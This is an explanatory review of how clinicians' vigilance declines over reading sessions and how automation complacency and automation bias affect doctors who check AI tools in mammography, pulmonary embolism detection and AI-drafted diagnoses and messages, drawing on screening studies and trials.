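Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found that sensitivity fell over a batch of readings. They analysed nearly 3 million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women, and counted a 15-minute gap as a break. Using a model, they estimated sensitivity at 88.6% for the 10th case in a batch and 85.9% for the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds per case to 23.

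With these figures, the formulas give a d′ of 2.83 at the 10th case and 2.82 at the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. Almost all of the Norwegian decline is therefore consistent with a stricter threshold. By the 150th case, the radiologists seem to have been about as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue as at the start, but less willing to call a doubtful image suspicious.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses that the English one avoids. It counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it left out cancers that both overlooked, and its sensitivity figures are too high. The order of cases was also far from random. Radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases of a batch, compared with 3.8 after the 66th case. In "batches" of a single case, the figure was 47.7. Backmann and colleagues suspect that co-workers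 sometimes pointed out suspicious images, which the radiologists then read first. They excluded the first three positions from their model, but they had no reversed lists to check the rest against.

The Norwegian and English results are similar, although one study reported a small decrease and the other no significant change. In the Norwegian model, correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the 10th case to 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of 10%. That is well within the English margin of error and close to the English central estimate of 8%, so both results could reflect the same modest loss.

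The difference, if real, may come from readers' initial thresholds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start out recalling many women with only minimal signs, so they can become stricter without missing many more cancers. In Norway, the same change in threshold may exclude more women who have cancer. English readers also took longer over each case, so they may have had more time to spare when they sped up. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers. The populations and screening intervals also differ, so the data can't settle the matter.

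### Radar rooms and airports

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues identified only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs among 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline. One was the Norwegian study. Another was a short Royal Air Force report from 1944, in which detection fell after 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft. The report gave few details of its methods and omitted the number of participants.

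The other two found little or no overall decline. In a study of North American air defence, researchers mixed simulated aircraft into the live radar picture of 16 operators. On average, the operators' detection did not fall over time. According to See, who describes the same study, detection did fall on the midnight shift. The average for all shifts would have hidden this decline, so a hospital should probably analyse its night shifts separately.

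At an international airport, some baggage screeners worked for their usual 20 minutes while others could work for as long as they wanted, up to an hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. But when the workload was high, the share detected fell over time.

In 2014, See concluded that realistic tasks gave much the same results as laboratory ones, but several of her examples were simulations. In one, 30 officers on a mock ship's bridge reacted more slowly at the end of a four-hour watch. People in a simulator know that their mistakes will not cause a real accident. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give other reasons why screening may differ from the laboratory. A radiologist decides how long to look at each image and when to take a break, and she may care more about finding a cancer than a volunteer does about detecting a pointer's movement. A shadow on a mammogram also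 stays visible, unlike a radar blip.

### Rules on breaks

Mackworth's results led to the advice that people do this kind of work for no more than 30 minutes at a time. Guidance for English cervical screening laboratories later called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30 minutes. The European breast screening guidelines of 2006 stated that radiologists' performance deteriorated after 30 to 40 minutes, but Backmann and colleagues say that such recommendations rest mainly on expert opinion.

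The English results suggest that frequent compulsory breaks in breast screening could do harm. After at least eight hours away from reading, experts began by recalling about 5% of women. When the analysis also included breaks as short as 20 minutes, the starting rate was 4.7%, so a short break seems to undo part of the fall in recall rate during a session. A reader who had to stop every 40 women would recall roughly 4% to 4.7% of them all day and never reach the lower rates seen later in a session. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had earlier reported a similar pattern at a single centre, where seven readers recalled more women in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10.

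Taylor-Phillips and colleagues want screening programmes to let experts read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row if they wish, with few interruptions and breaks of their own choosing. Readers in the study could stop when they felt tired, so they probably felt able to continue in the sessions that reached 200. The results don't show what happens when a reader has to continue, for example because the list is long and a colleague is ill.

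Backmann and colleagues suggest shorter batches of about 60 to 70 cases. In their model, sensitivity falls steadily from the 10th case to the 300th, so their own results give no particular reason to choose that size. They based the suggestion partly on laboratory research and on a small study in which 13 radiologists began to blink more after 20 three-dimensional breast scans.

The right limit probably also depends on the type of image. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a study of readers training on a short form of breast MRI, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in one batch. Each scan has more images to check than a mammogram. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments that used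 test sets with an unusually high share of abnormal cases. According to Backmann and colleagues, sensitivity fell and specificity rose over 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays or 100 chest CT scans, but not over 27 to 50 mammograms. The mammogram sets were also the shortest, so session length may explain the difference just as well as image type.

### When the clinician reviews AI output

The English and Norwegian readers worked without AI. A tool could change how rare the targets are, who sets the pace and how actively the clinician searches, and all three affect vigilance.

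Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them, or 1 in 125, have cancer. An AI tool flags 72 of the women with cancer and 992 healthy women. About 1 in 15 of the flagged women has cancer, compared with 8 of the 8,936 unflagged women, or about 1 in 1,100. A reader who learns these odds may search the unflagged images more briefly and want stronger evidence before recalling anyone. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which people detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rarer, and their thresholds for reporting a target also rose more over the session. If radiologists react in the same way, omission errors would be the main errors to monitor late in a session.

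The tool in this example could also help. If the hospital gave a radiologist only the flagged images, she would see cancers far more often than in ordinary screening, which should make her more willing to report them. But the 8 cancers in the unflagged group would be missed unless someone else read those images and found them.

Pace may matter even more. When an AI tool marks suspicious growths on live video during a bowel examination, the doctor's task is more like monitoring radar than reading mammograms, because a mark may vanish when the camera moves. The doctor can go back, but only if she noticed the mark. Even where images stay still, a hospital may buy AI to get through more cases per hour. The airport study suggests that a higher workload could produce a decline that was absent at the old pace.

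A clinician who checks a machine's marks searches less actively than one who starts with an unmarked image. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the same change in industry, where automation turned operators from active controllers into supervisors who watch for faults. Such watching is hard to sustain. In a test that See describes, 42 camera surveillance operators watched 90 minutes of realistic video, looking for four kinds of behaviour. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60% in the second. Complacency may also make doctors search less, but it doesn't necessarily get worse during the day.

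On the other hand, an AI mark might bring back a reader whose attention has drifted, as Mackworth's telephone message did. Nobody can tell from mammography without AI which of these effects would be strongest. Hospitals need to measure readers' accuracy over full sessions, with the AI output on the screen and at their normal working speed.

Body sensors might warn of falling alertness during a session, whereas hit rates and response times are available only afterwards. In the healthcare part of *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), the main physical signs of vigilance were heart rate, skin temperature, the skin's electrical activity and eye movements. The research included a task in which participants read heart tracings. But an alert doctor can still accept a wrong output, so a hospital would need to show that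 the sensor readings predict missed errors before relying on them.

### The records a hospital needs

Most of the necessary data already exists in hospital software, though often in separate systems. The hospital needs to know who read each case, whether she could see a colleague's decision, and the order in which she read her cases. That order may differ from the worklist, and the English trial had to adapt the national screening software to record when readers took cases out of turn.

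Every decision needs a time stamp. Recording when the clinician opened the case also helps to separate reading from interruptions. Breaks are harder to identify, because twenty minutes without a decision might be a coffee break or a difficult biopsy that left the radiologist more tired. Trying several definitions of a break, as the English researchers did, at least shows whether the result depends on the definition. Rotas can add the time of day and the hours already worked.

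For each case, the hospital should store what the AI displayed, when it appeared and which software version produced it. Without these records, nobody can calculate separate catch rates for the start and end of a session, and agreement rates can't replace catch rates.

AI can also spoil the comparison by changing the order of cases. Many hospitals want a tool to put the most suspicious scans first. The late cases would then contain fewer cancers, so a fall in recalls over the session would be weak evidence of a change in the reader's performance. One solution is to take urgent cases out and shuffle the rest. Another is to reverse the list for half of the sessions, as in the English trial.

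Finally, measuring accuracy requires finding out which decisions were right. For women who were recalled, biopsy results arrive within weeks. For those sent home, the hospital has to wait for later diagnoses. The English researchers obtained these from the national cancer registry for three years after screening. Without this step, a hospital can measure recalls and reading speed but not whether its readers missed more cancers.

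Even with perfect records, a single hospital may have too few cancers to measure a change in sensitivity precisely. Suppose it screens 20,000 women a year, 160 of whom have cancer, and compares the half of its readings made early in a session with the half made late. It could measure a fall in recalls from 4.7% to 3.7% to within about half a percentage point. But with 80 cancers in each half, a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 77% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If the AI misses 10% of the cancers, the hospital would have only 16 cases a year for testing whether readers catch what the AI missed. Hospitals can pool their data to get more cases. Airports avoid the shortage by adding simulated threats to the X-ray images of real bags.

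## Failing to check a tool that is usually right

A radiologist who has just started her worklist and isn't tired can still miss an AI tool's error because her attention is on something else. This is automation complacency. In the classic experiments, the people who failed to check were busy with other work, although the term suggests laziness.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes the core of complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the tasks a person still does by hand. A vigilance decrement, by contrast, can affect someone who has only one dull task.

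### Experiments in simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

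For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

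A radiologist who only has to review an AI's marks is in much the same position as the people with a single task, while a ward nurse who watches a sepsis program as she gives out medicines is closer to the people with three. But *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study, notes that researchers have also observed automation bias in people with only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify.

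The 1993 experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment that instead varied how reliable the automation was. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Eye tracking supports the idea that attention is the problem. People who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. However, two attempts to reduce complacency by moving that display to the centre of the screen failed, so having the information in view is apparently not enough.

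Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. It reports both in experts as well as novices. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Experiencing a tool's failures can lead people to check it more, but perhaps only for the kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid missed some faults for one group, while the other group was only told that it might fail. The first group went on to check the alarm function more and make fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses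 no more than the second group did and made as many commission errors. If clinicians learn in the same way, a nurse who has seen a sepsis program fail to flag a sick patient may watch her other patients more closely but still accept the program's next wrong diagnosis.

Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire that a hospital might use to identify complacent staff, and tried it on 475 online respondents. People who valued monitoring more also said they would check automated systems more often in imagined situations (the monitoring scale correlated at −0.42 with imagined complacency). This moderate correlation is between two self-reports, so it is weak evidence about what people would do on a ward.

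### When less checking makes sense

If a tool is nearly always right, a clinician who checks it less may be using her time well. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in the system's design.

The article also describes a proposal by safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the term with two plainer ones, risk perception and risk tolerance. One doctor may skim her AI-drafted notes because she believes they contain no errors. Another may know the error rate and accept it. Telling them the true rate could change the first doctor's behaviour, but the second already knows it.

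To settle whether someone checks too little, researchers need a standard for how much checking is right. A simple version is that checking an output is worthwhile if

*e* × *q* × *L* > *k*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *q* is the chance that a check reveals an error when there is one, *L* is the harm from an undetected error, and *k* is the burden of the check, in the same units as *L*.

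Suppose a family doctor takes two minutes to check a draft note and finds 60% of the serious errors. If 1 draft in 20 contains a serious error, she catches one for every 33 notes she checks, which takes a little over an hour. If the software improves until only 1 draft in 1,000 contains one, each error she catches takes about 56 hours of checking, time she could spend seeing patients. Whether she should keep checking every note depends on how much harm the error would do, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

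By this standard, a doctor who checks less after the software improves is complacent only if she cuts back too far. But to judge how much checking is enough, she needs to know the error rate, which she learns mainly by checking. If she stops altogether, she won't notice when an update makes the software worse. The error rate and the harm an error could do also vary within a note, so it may make sense to check every drug dose and skim the social history. A hospital could reasonably ask for more checking than the formula supports for any single note, because the checks also show whether the software still works.

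A missed error alone is poor evidence of complacency. Suppose the best strategy for someone with several tasks is to glance at a gauge every 10 seconds, and a fault shows for 4 seconds. She will miss 6 faults in 10 even though she follows that strategy. Researchers therefore have to measure how often she checks and compare that with the best rate. Merritt and colleagues add that inferring complacency only from errors is somewhat circular, since common definitions of complacency already include the errors.

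*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this comparison for a flight simulation. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, finds the one with the lowest penalty, and applies the result to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

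In this model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above, a better tool needs fewer checks. How much checking is best therefore depends on which costs the modeller includes, and for clinical work someone would have to put a value on a missed cancer and on a minute of a radiologist's time. The clinical experiments have mostly measured how often clinicians go wrong when the AI does, which is simpler.

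### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool, which gave suspicious regions a score out of 100 and marked every region that scored 10 or more.

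The researchers chose the cases so that the tool was often wrong, but the errors were ones it had actually made. It had correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had also wrongly marked 14 healthy women and correctly left 6 unmarked.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Measure (median reader) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers it missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women it marked | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

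Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 when working alone but only 5 or 6 with the AI. The tool appears to have caused these omission errors, because the same readers had recalled many of the same women six weeks earlier without it.

Readers cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked when they used the AI than when they read alone, which is the opposite of what would be expected from automation bias. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one healthy woman whom 6 of the 10 readers marked for recall when they read alone. The AI put three marks on her images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only 2 readers then marked her for recall. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

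Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists handle false alarms well. That seems generous, because a specificity of 39% means the median reader still recalled most of these women. The cases were hard, though, since readers had recalled even more of them without AI.

A stricter threshold for recalling anyone in the second round would produce the same pattern. Every reader worked without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of reading the cases again. Adding a third round without AI, or randomizing the order of the rounds, would have helped. The eye-tracking results are evidence against a general change, because according to Hall the readers' gaze patterns changed only on the cases where the AI was wrong.

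Those changes were small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, the average pause lasted 0.54 seconds with the tool and 0.56 without it, according to the abstract by Taib and colleagues, although AuntMinnie reports these figures for the missed cancers. Taib and colleagues interpret the results to mean that readers searched less where the AI marked nothing and looked more superficially at its false marks.

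A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers found barely half as many of these cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer, were unsure, and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. Researchers could test this with the eye-tracking data by comparing how often readers looked at the tumour but passed it with how often they never looked there.

Looking less at unmarked areas can also save time when the AI has marked the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. But looking less at unmarked areas can also lead radiologists to miss a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

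Whether patients gain overall depends on how often each happens. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 80 had cancer and the AI missed 8 of them. If the absence of a mark lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on those 8, they will miss 2 or 3 more cancers. The AI's marks offset this loss if they raise sensitivity on the other 72 by about 4 percentage points. Taib and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with readers finding more cancers in total when they use the tool, but it doesn't measure the net effect in screening.

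A tool's misses may be more dangerous than its false alarms. Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce misses without adding marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Developers can't easily do this by adjusting the threshold, because lowering it catches more cancers by marking more regions.

Other researchers have planted errors in the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, then with AI and a heatmap of the areas that influenced its output. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion, which made them wrong but believable. Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate of automation bias was 41.7% with the AI alone and 20.0% with the heatmaps.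 Even with heatmaps, the most experienced made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. The study had only two radiologists at each level of experience, too few to conclude much about the effect of experience in general.

### Wrong diagnoses and draft messages

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which can give a doctor reasons to believe a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

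Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed set also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

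Because only half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, the damage per wrong recommendation was probably about twice the average, or 28 points, if the three sound ones did as much good as in the other group. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician reports, so most of them chose to use advice they could have ignored. Their training evidently did not protect them fully. But every participant had received it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. (The same group has also run a trial of nudges meant to reduce such errors.)

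Reviewing a drafted reply to a patient leaves a doctor with less to do than making a diagnosis, and may give them less reason to think. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area would catch errors in AI-drafted replies, in a simulation that PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and 4 of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

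Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits. They missed two thirds of the errors, so they must have edited a good number of the other drafts without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded those physicians as attentive. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Lack of time is an obvious possible reason for failing to check a tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images. The estimates came from a working AI system that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

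An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. The time limit did not make this more common, but it did make the errors larger, consistent with the AI's figure having influenced experts more under time pressure. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

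The 7% figure is lower than the other results, but it is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. When experts were right at first and the AI was wrong, they must have given up their answer more than 7% of the time. However, some of these changes would have happened without the AI, because pathologists' estimates vary a good deal on this task. The same person may estimate 27% one week and 23% two weeks later. A group that made both estimates without the AI would show how often this happens.

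### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have responded to such findings by arguing that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician may also go wrong after hearing a mistaken diagnosis from a senior colleague or reading one in a referral letter. If so, the fall in scores reflects how people handle bad information in general, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

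The objection applies most directly to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Their control group received correct AI advice, so the 14-point difference combines the help that the other group lost with any harm from the errors. If physicians working alone would have scored 73% on these cases, then the flawed recommendations did no net harm, and the gap exists because correct recommendations raised the control group's score. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't rule this out.

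A better trial would give one group of physicians no advice, a second group wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, and a third the same advice, word for word, labelled as coming from a colleague. Suppose physicians score 75% with no advice, 62% with the colleague label and 60% with the AI label. Wrong information would then account for 13 of the 15 points lost with the AI label, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be largely right. If the score with the AI label were 50% instead, the label would account for about half of the loss. Adding groups given correct advice under each label would show whether physicians trust the AI more in general or are only worse at spotting its mistakes.

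Omission errors, in which people miss something the tool didn't flag, are harder to attribute to a wrong argument from the tool, because it gave none. *Automation*, a study of automated decision aids, compared how people responded to the same events with and without an aid. It concluded that the omission errors would not have occurred without the aid. The aid still improved overall accuracy from about 84% to 89%.

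Taib and colleagues also had the unaided comparison that the ChatGPT trial lacked. Neither study shows that a human assistant who overlooked the same things would have done less damage. Researchers could test this in breast screening, where second readers in many English centres can already see the first reader's decision. They could show two groups identical marks, telling one group that the marks came from an AI and the other that they came from a colleague.

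Whether clinicians follow wrong advice because it is labelled as AI matters more for choosing a remedy than for patient safety, since a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation has made the same mistake whoever wrote it. If the label is the cause, teaching clinicians about AI might help. If any wrong suggestion does the same damage, it may be better to have clinicians form their own view before they see a suggestion. Software can also give the same bad advice about thousands of patients in a week, which a colleague can't do.

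### The limits of a single sitting

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening with eye tracking | 10 | 47% |
| Mammograms with altered recommendations | 6 | At least 30% |
| ChatGPT diagnoses (flawed set) | 22 | 50% |
| Draft replies to patients | 20 | 22% |
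| Tumour cell estimates | 28 | About half |

Researchers need that many errors to measure a catch rate, but including them changes the task. If a tool misses 8 cancers per 10,000 women, a radiologist who reads 50 women's mammograms a day would encounter one of the missed cancers about every 25 working days. She would need well over a year to encounter the 14 that readers in the eye-tracking study saw in one set of 60.

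The simulator experiments suggest that frequent failures make people check more, so clinicians could do worse in practice than these results indicate. Cancer was also much more common in the eye-tracking study than in routine screening. Two thirds of the women in the study had cancer, compared with about 0.4% in North American screening, according to the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe in an editorial on another mammography study, which Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports. Wolfe stressed that this rate strongly affects how people search. Readers who expect a cancer in most images presumably look hard for one even where the AI has marked nothing.

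Participants also know that researchers are testing them, which could bias the results in either direction. They may check more carefully than usual because they expect planted errors, or less carefully because no patient receives the messages they approve in a simulation. Comparing the same clinicians' catch rates in a test and in routine work, with planted errors in both, would show which effect is larger.

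The experiments are also too short for habits to form. Hall notes that the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues knew mammography well but had little experience with AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers who are used to a good tool might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

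## How reliance changes over months and years

Researchers need records of real work over months or years to find out whether clinicians check a tool less once they are used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed such records from a large US health system that uses AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. By the second year, radiologists there rejected far fewer of the tool's positive findings, but the study can't show whether this was good or bad for patients.

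### Five years with a clot detector

The health system introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The study covers 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024 and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports, of whom only 187 read scans after the tool arrived. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert and a preview of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The typical radiologist had already opened the scan before nearly every alert arrived, so the tool worked more as a second opinion than as a way to sort the queue.

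In the first year, radiologists reported no clot in 30% of the scans where the tool had detected one. By the second year this rate had fallen to 12%, and it then roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, radiologists reported one in 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI tool's negative findings more readily than its positive ones. But about nine scans in ten show no clot, so radiologists would agree with most negative findings even if they ignored the tool. Disagreement was about equally common in each direction, with the tool alone reporting a clot in 1.7% of all scans and the radiologist alone in 1.6%.

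Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected positive findings. The 95th-percentile rejection rate was about 65% at the start, fell to 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five, while the median fell from about 20% to zero. Women rejected 11.6% of positive findings and men 18.0%, but experience made no clear difference.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the rebound may reflect too much deference at first, followed by more independent judgement. However, the radiologist at the 95th percentile may be a different person each year, and some of the spread in rejection rates is probably noise because many radiologists read few of these scans. At the median reading volume, a radiologist would see about seven positive findings a year. Even if everyone had the same underlying rejection rate of 12%, about 4 in 10 would reject none of the seven by chance, and 1 in 5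 would reject at least two.

The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the mouse over the preview before signing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this hover rate.

| Average hover rate | Positive findings rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

They suggest that radiologists who rarely hovered bypassed the alerts and relied on their own judgement, while those who hovered most examined the evidence and found reasons to reject it. Radiologists may instead open the preview because they already doubt the finding. Either way, those who hovered most and least seem to work very differently, although their rejection rates are almost identical. The groups are small, so the pattern needs confirming elsewhere.

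Repeat scans give a rough check on whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the tool's positive finding, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot on the repeat scan in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. Where only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, both found none on the repeat scan in 54% of cases.

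These percentages correspond to only about 26 patients with a rejected finding and about 48 with a clot that only the radiologist reported. A later scan also can't establish what the first one showed, because treatment may have dissolved the clot or a new one may have formed.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' unadjusted figures, 30-day mortality rose from 4.34% before the tool was introduced to 5.13% afterward, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. One-year mortality barely changed, and they describe mortality overall as roughly unchanged. The tool may not have caused the 30-day rise, since the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75% and the later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic. Still, these figures don't show that patients were safe while radiologists rejected fewer findings.

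### Telling learning from deference

Radiologists may have rejected fewer findings because they learned when the tool was right. Or they may have come to defer to it, which would be automation bias. The rejection rate can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on three unknown quantities:

rejection rate = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *c*

Here *e* is the share of the tool's positive findings that are wrong, *r* is the share of right findings that radiologists reject, and *c* is their catch rate, the share of wrong findings they reject. Learning lowers *r* without lowering *c*, while deference lowers both. If the tool improves, *e* falls, which also reduces rejections as long as radiologists reject wrong findings more often than right ones.

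Suppose the tool flags 1,000 scans a year, of which 850 show a clot and 150 are false alarms.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Rejection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 190 | 110 | 30% | 73% |
| Second year, if radiologists learn | 10 | 110 | 12% | 73% |
| Second year, if radiologists defer | 76 | 44 | 12% | 29% |

If radiologists learn, they accept 40 false alarms in the second year, the same as in the first. If they defer, they accept 106, and those patients may receive unnecessary blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

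In this example, radiologists who defer to the tool also become more accurate on average. They judge 770 of the flagged scans correctly in the first year and 818 in the second, because most of the tool's findings are correct and they now reject fewer real clots. If they learn instead, they judge 950 correctly in the second year. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't prove that radiologists still check the tool. If an update later made the tool worse, radiologists who had learned would catch many more of the new errors than those who had deferred.

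To separate learning from deference, researchers have to establish independently which flagged scans show a clot, then track how often radiologists accept the tool's right and wrong findings separately over time. Experts who see neither the tool's output nor the original report could reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year. The sample has to include findings that radiologists accepted, because a radiologist who defers to the tool errs by accepting its wrong findings. Researchers can't use the radiologist's own report as the answer, because every rejection would then count as correct.

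A large health system could measure how often its radiologists catch the tool's false alarms by having experts reread a sample of flagged scans. If the experts reread 500 a year and 15% were false alarms, the estimate would rest on 75 cases. Its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, easily small enough to tell a catch rate of 73% from one of 29%. Checking whether radiologists still find clots that the tool misses would take a much larger sample, because such clots are rare among unflagged scans.

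Even then, the catch rate could fall even if the radiologists haven't changed. An update might remove the tool's obvious false alarms and leave only those that would fool almost anyone. The experts should therefore also grade how hard each error is to spot, so that researchers can compare similar errors across years.

### Changes in software, staff and patients

The fall in rejections may reflect changes to the software more than learning or deference. During the study, the vendor integrated the tool more closely with the reading queue and the image viewer. A clearer preview could show a radiologist a small clot she had overlooked, regardless of how long she had used the tool.

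The staff changed too. Radiologists who read scans after the tool arrived were active for an average of only 1.7 years, so many of those who rejected findings in the first year had probably left by the fifth. Sites also joined at different times, and the yearly figures are simple averages across sites, with years counted from the first installation in 2019. A new site with unusually trusting radiologists would have lowered the average even if nobody had changed their habits.

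The average radiologist read about twice as many of these scans per month as in the years before the tool, which may have left less time to question a finding. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the tool to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. A change in the mix of patients is a less convincing explanation, because rejections fell similarly among emergency scans alone.

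A stronger design follows the same clinicians and compares work that the AI affects with work that it doesn't. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) did this at two Beijing hospitals that introduced AI for finding lung nodules. It covered 74 radiologists who wrote reports both before and after the AI was introduced, and used their reports on other parts of the body for comparison.

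At one hospital, drafting a chest report took 9.2 minutes before the AI, 8.5 minutes in the first year with it and about 6.6 minutes in the second. Drafting times for other scans hardly changed. A study that stopped after a year would have missed most of the reduction. The other hospital had only one year of data with the AI, and its drafting times did not change significantly.

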